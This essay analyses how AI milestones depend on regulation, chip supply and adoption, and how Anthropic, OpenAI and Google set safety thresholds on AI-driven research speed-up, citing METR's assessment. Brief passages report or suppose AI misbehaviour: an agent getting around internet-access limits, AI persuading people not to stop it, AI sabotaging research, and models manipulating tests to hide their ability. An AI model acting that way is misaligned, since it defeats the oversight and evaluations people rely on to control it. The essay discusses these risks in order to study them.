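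Suppose a milestone requires AI to make most consumer loan decisions with no person involved, and a system exists that can do so. In a country with no rule on the subject, banks may hand these decisions to the system within two years, and it meets the milestone. In the European Union in 2028, the AI Act requires banks to have people who can oversee and overrule the system. The Act doesn't ban automated lending, but if banks respond by having staff check most decisions, the same system does not meet the milestone.

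The result also depends on the date. Without the postponement, the European rules would already apply, and a definition that refers to "today's law" would give a different answer for the same software.

Medicines face stricter rules. A company has to test a new drug on people and get a regulator's authorisation before selling it. Cowen points out that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of approvals would become the limit. Suppose trials and regulators can handle 50 promising drugs a year, and researchers already supply 60. If AI raises that supply to 600, patients still get at most 50 new drugs a year.

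AI could transform medicine years sooner in a country that authorises drugs after early safety trials than in one that waits for full evidence that they work. A milestone defined by capability, such as designing drugs that work, does not depend on when countries authorise them. But nobody can be sure that the drugs work until enough people have taken them, so the ability may stay unproven until a regulator allows trials.

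Someone who wants to make a pathogen will not seek a regulator's approval. The rules that might stop them cover laboratories and the sale of genetic material, and predate the AI. A country's protection from an AI-designed virus therefore need not depend on how strict its drug regulator is.

### Whether regulation delays danger

In a comment on Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines*, one reader claimed that regulation would greatly delay the broad deployment of transformative AI but barely affect when AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He thought the catastrophe might come before most of the economy was automated, even if AI could in theory have automated it. Barnett found this surprising because a tax on AI chips would delay both. The reader replied that he had meant rules on replacing jobs. He agreed that rules on AI development would delay the danger, but thought governments were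 much less likely to adopt those.

The delay from a chip tax depends on how fast AI would improve without it. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. A 100% tax doubles the price of chips, so the same budget buys half as many. If effective compute doubles every year, developers make up the loss in about a year. Another commenter argued that the delay would be only months. Controls that reduced effective compute by 99% would set developers back by 6.6 doublings, or more than six years with yearly doubling. Barnett put the chance of controls that severe at over 10%. Such controls would have to cover most of the world, since chipmakers could otherwise sell to countries without them.

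The record so far gives the claim some support. A commenter on another of Barnett's essays, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, replied that recent AI policies had taken a huge amount of work, much of it by people worried about catastrophe. The commenter suggested looking at China, where those worries have less influence, to see what governments do without them. China introduced rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in early 2022. Both concern AI that the public already encounters, which is the kind the claim predicts governments will regulate.

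Rules on deployment can indirectly delay danger from AI. Companies pay for larger models with revenue from existing ones and with money from investors, who expect customers. A ban on AI in law, finance and medicine across the richest countries would shrink the market behind Erdil's $20 trillion figure and might slow the building of data centres. Developers also learn from wide use how their systems fail. The size of these effects is unknown, and a government or a very rich company could keep paying for research without customers.

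Some dangers also depend on adoption. Alexander thinks AI could pass the point of no return either by being superhuman and widely used, or by being so much more capable than people that it needs less adoption. Rules on deployment delay the first route but may do little about the second. He names persuasion as the easiest way around such rules, because a persuasive enough AI could convince people not to stop it before it is widely used.

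His median estimate for the diffusion gap is ten years. His median for the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is clearly smarter than the best human experts in most fields is four years. In most of the futures he imagines, then, superhuman AI exists before the earlier kind has finished spreading. A licensing law that added ten years to the diffusion gap would protect many jobs and might keep AI out of the banks, but it would do little to delay superhuman AI unless it also cut the money or computing power that goes into research.

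## Company thresholds based on how much AI speeds up research

Superhuman AI will probably be developed inside a few companies, and those companies have written rules for what happens when AI starts doing much of their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety policy with thresholds at which they intend to take stronger precautions. Most of the thresholds describe an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For AI research, though, each company also considers how much faster its own work has become. This is a milestone defined by AI's impact on one company rather than on the world. The supply of chips limits that impact, much as robots and power stations limit AI's impact on the wider economy, and the impact also depends on how quickly the company's own staff adopt AI.

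### What would meet each threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The second also requires that automated research be a plausible reason for much of the doubling and that the trend look likely to speed up further.

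OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), which OpenAI was still applying in August 2026, has a High and a Critical level for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "acceleration" of AI research from "automation" of it.

| Company | What would meet the threshold | Ability or realised speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost | Ability, with a cost limit |
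| Anthropic | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation | Realised speed-up, or a forecast of it |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect on the company's staff, with 2024 as the reference world |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | Ability |
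| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Realised speed-up |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model leads to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Realised speed-up |
| Google, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Ability, with a cost limit |

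The companies link these thresholds to safety measures. OpenAI won't deploy a model at a High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at a Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Google recommends tighter security against theft at each of its levels, with the tightest security at the automation level. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

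Anthropic's clause about doubling the rate of progress can require algorithmic progress to more than double. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means achieving two years' gain, which is 81-fold, in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. The more a company's progress normally comes from buying chips, the more its researchers have to speed up before the total doubles.

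The policy therefore warns against confusing this with researchers becoming twice as productive. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which Anthropic acknowledges could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. The newer wording replaces those dates with a comparison to how fast progress would be if AI contributed little to research. Nobody can observe that rate directly, and it will be harder to estimate the less recent experience Anthropic has of working without AI.

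### One model in two companies

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how the same model can meet a threshold in one company and miss it in another:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Here *f* is the share of research time that AI can accelerate, and *k* is how many times faster AI makes it. Suppose a model makes coding and analysis 50 times faster. In Company A, these take up half of a 100-day project, and researchers spend the other half waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. The 50 days of work shrink to one, but the 50 days of waiting remain, so the project takes 51 days and the speed-up is 1.96. Company B has plenty of chips, and its researchers wait only a fifth of the time, so *f* is 0.8 and the speed-up is 4.6.

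Company B easily passes a twofold threshold. Company A just misses it and could not more than double its research speed however fast the model worked, like the builder with instant planning. Even Company B would miss OpenAI's fivefold standard, which requires *f* to be about 0.82.

If Company A buys enough chips to halve the waiting, its project takes 26 days with AI and would take 75 without, so the speed-up due to AI rises from 1.96 to 2.9 with no change to the model. This complicates the part of Anthropic's policy that is meant to separate automation from other causes, such as more computing power or more staff. The chips have made the AI more useful, and no calculation can determine how much of the time they save together is due to each.

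The formula leaves out ways around the bottleneck. Researchers can work on another project while they wait, and AI may find experiments that need fewer chips, which would raise *f*. The formula measures how fast people finish projects, so it would overstate progress if each new discovery were harder than the last.

### Code, leadership and measured progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the second.

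Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, even writing it instantly would make research only about 1.4 times as fast.

Evidence from ordinary software supports the same conclusion. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. In the formula, coding 2.8 times as fast would produce 1.3 times as many releases if coding made up about 36% of the work. Research at an AI company differs from the projects they studied because much of the waiting is for experiments rather than for customers or reviewers.

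Staff surveys give much higher numbers. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that figure were accurate and research went only twice as fast overall, about 45% of research time would have to be work that AI didn't speed up. That is possible, but the employees may have overestimated. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

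METR has since measured progress more directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

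The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve fastest.

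METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The current rate is 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling, so an overall rate of 2 times the old one could be enough if AI's share stayed similar.

### A threshold met by forecast

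Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have been close to twofold for months. In the public version of its August risk report, it put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

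Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. After reading the METR assessment in November, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

A few days later, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but for a different reason. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. In the 9 November system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

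The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a model and the other the company's direction. They also show why the words "or expect" matter, since without them Anthropic would have had to wait for the doubling to appear in its results. The wording makes the threshold more like Epoch AI's definition of transformative AI, which covers what AI would do once people deploy it widely.

A benchmark trend measures research that has already happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend risks acting late. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, and even after a year of faster progress, METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Zinner reports that Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A company that required strong statistical evidence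 of a doubling could easily train another model or two before it had that evidence.

A forecast comes earlier but is harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. He may well be right, and the problem is specific to this kind of threshold. A company can publish a model's score on a virology test without telling its competitors how to build the model, but explaining why its research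 has sped up would come close to telling them how to speed up theirs.

Outsiders who rely on released models will also see less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### What a pause does to the measure

AI companies slowed their own work several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines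 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

A pause lowers a company's realised speed-up without changing what any model can do. Suppose a company progresses at twice its normal rate but stops completely for six weeks. Its rate over the whole year is 2 × 46/52, or 1.77, so it misses a twofold threshold. OpenAI's fivefold standard is more sensitive to pauses because it concerns the time between generations. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024 and now takes four, a two-week pause lengthens that to six and cuts the speed-up from 5 to 3.3. The real pauses stopped only some of the work, so their effects would be smaller, but they could still matter for a company whose estimate is 1.9, just below the twofold threshold.

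This is only partly a fault. A pause does reduce the danger that new abilities will arrive faster than people can prepare for them, so the measure should fall. But a company would be making a mistake if it relaxed its security in response, since it would still have the same models on its computers and research could return to full speed within days.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60–90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

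A toy example shows why a fixed wait could matter. Suppose one generation of AI takes ten weeks to build and each new model cuts the time for the next by a fifth. The generations then take 10, 8, 6.4 weeks and so on, which adds up to less than 50 weeks, so in theory infinitely many fit into a year. If developers must wait 14 days each time, at most 26 fit, and if they must wait 60–90 days, at most four to six. This limit would hold however good the models became at research. But it wouldn't limit how much each generation improved on the last, and older models could go on doing research during the wait.

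### Why companies measure their own speed

Google gives the best reason for using realised speed-up, which is that it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. If a model hasn't sped up Google's research, it probably wouldn't speed up anyone else's much, so Google can use its own progress as evidence alongside its tests. For most other dangers, a company's own experience is a poor guide and Google has to test cautiously, because an attacker may try much harder than the company to get something harmful out of a model.

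This argument is about effort, but chips also matter. A model that speeds up research by a factor of 1.96 at Company A could speed it up by a factor of 4.6 if someone stole it and ran it in a country with as many chips as Company B. Company A's own speed-up would then badly understate the thief's gain. The argument is safest for a company with more chips than anyone who might steal from it.

Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so someone who stole only the model would lack much of what made it useful. This is one reason Google recommends lighter security at the acceleration level than at the automation level. A model that can do a whole research team's work depends less on the company's systems and workflows, so it would keep more of its value if stolen.

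Whether a company should measure speed or ability depends on the threat. If the danger is that progress will outrun safety work, it should measure how much AI has actually sped up research. The danger from theft depends on what the model could do elsewhere, so the company should measure ability. An AI that sabotages its developers' research needs access and trust, and it could have both at a company where progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3.

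### Tests of research ability

Companies could instead test whether a model can do research tasks before they rely on it for real work. Google uses such tests for early warning that a model is approaching one of its levels. The tests don't require a year of data, and a chip shortage or a two-week pause at the company wouldn't change the result.

But the tests have become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its previous threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. Tests with clear answers also tend not to measure the judgment needed to choose what to study. Anthropic also warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, in which case a low score could come from a model hiding its ability.

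Companies also mostly judge for themselves whether they have reached these thresholds. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* observes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but that its system card lists no outside tests for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgment. METR's weeks at Anthropic were an improvement, though Anthropic still decided what METR could publish.

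A company could combine the two approaches by running a trial under fixed conditions. It would give similar research projects to several teams with the same number of chips, let only some teams use the new model, and compare how long they took. Repeating the trial with twice as many chips would show how much the result depended on chips, and therefore how much more a better-equipped thief might gain. In effect, the company would specify a reference world and then build it. It could have results within weeks of finishing a model, before the model had changed the company's overall rate of progress.

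Such trials would slow a company's research while its competitors carried on, since some researchers would have to work without their best tools. Few projects are alike enough to compare, so the results would be noisy. A trial of a few weeks would also miss any gains that come only after a company reorganises its research around the model, as factories did around the electric motor.
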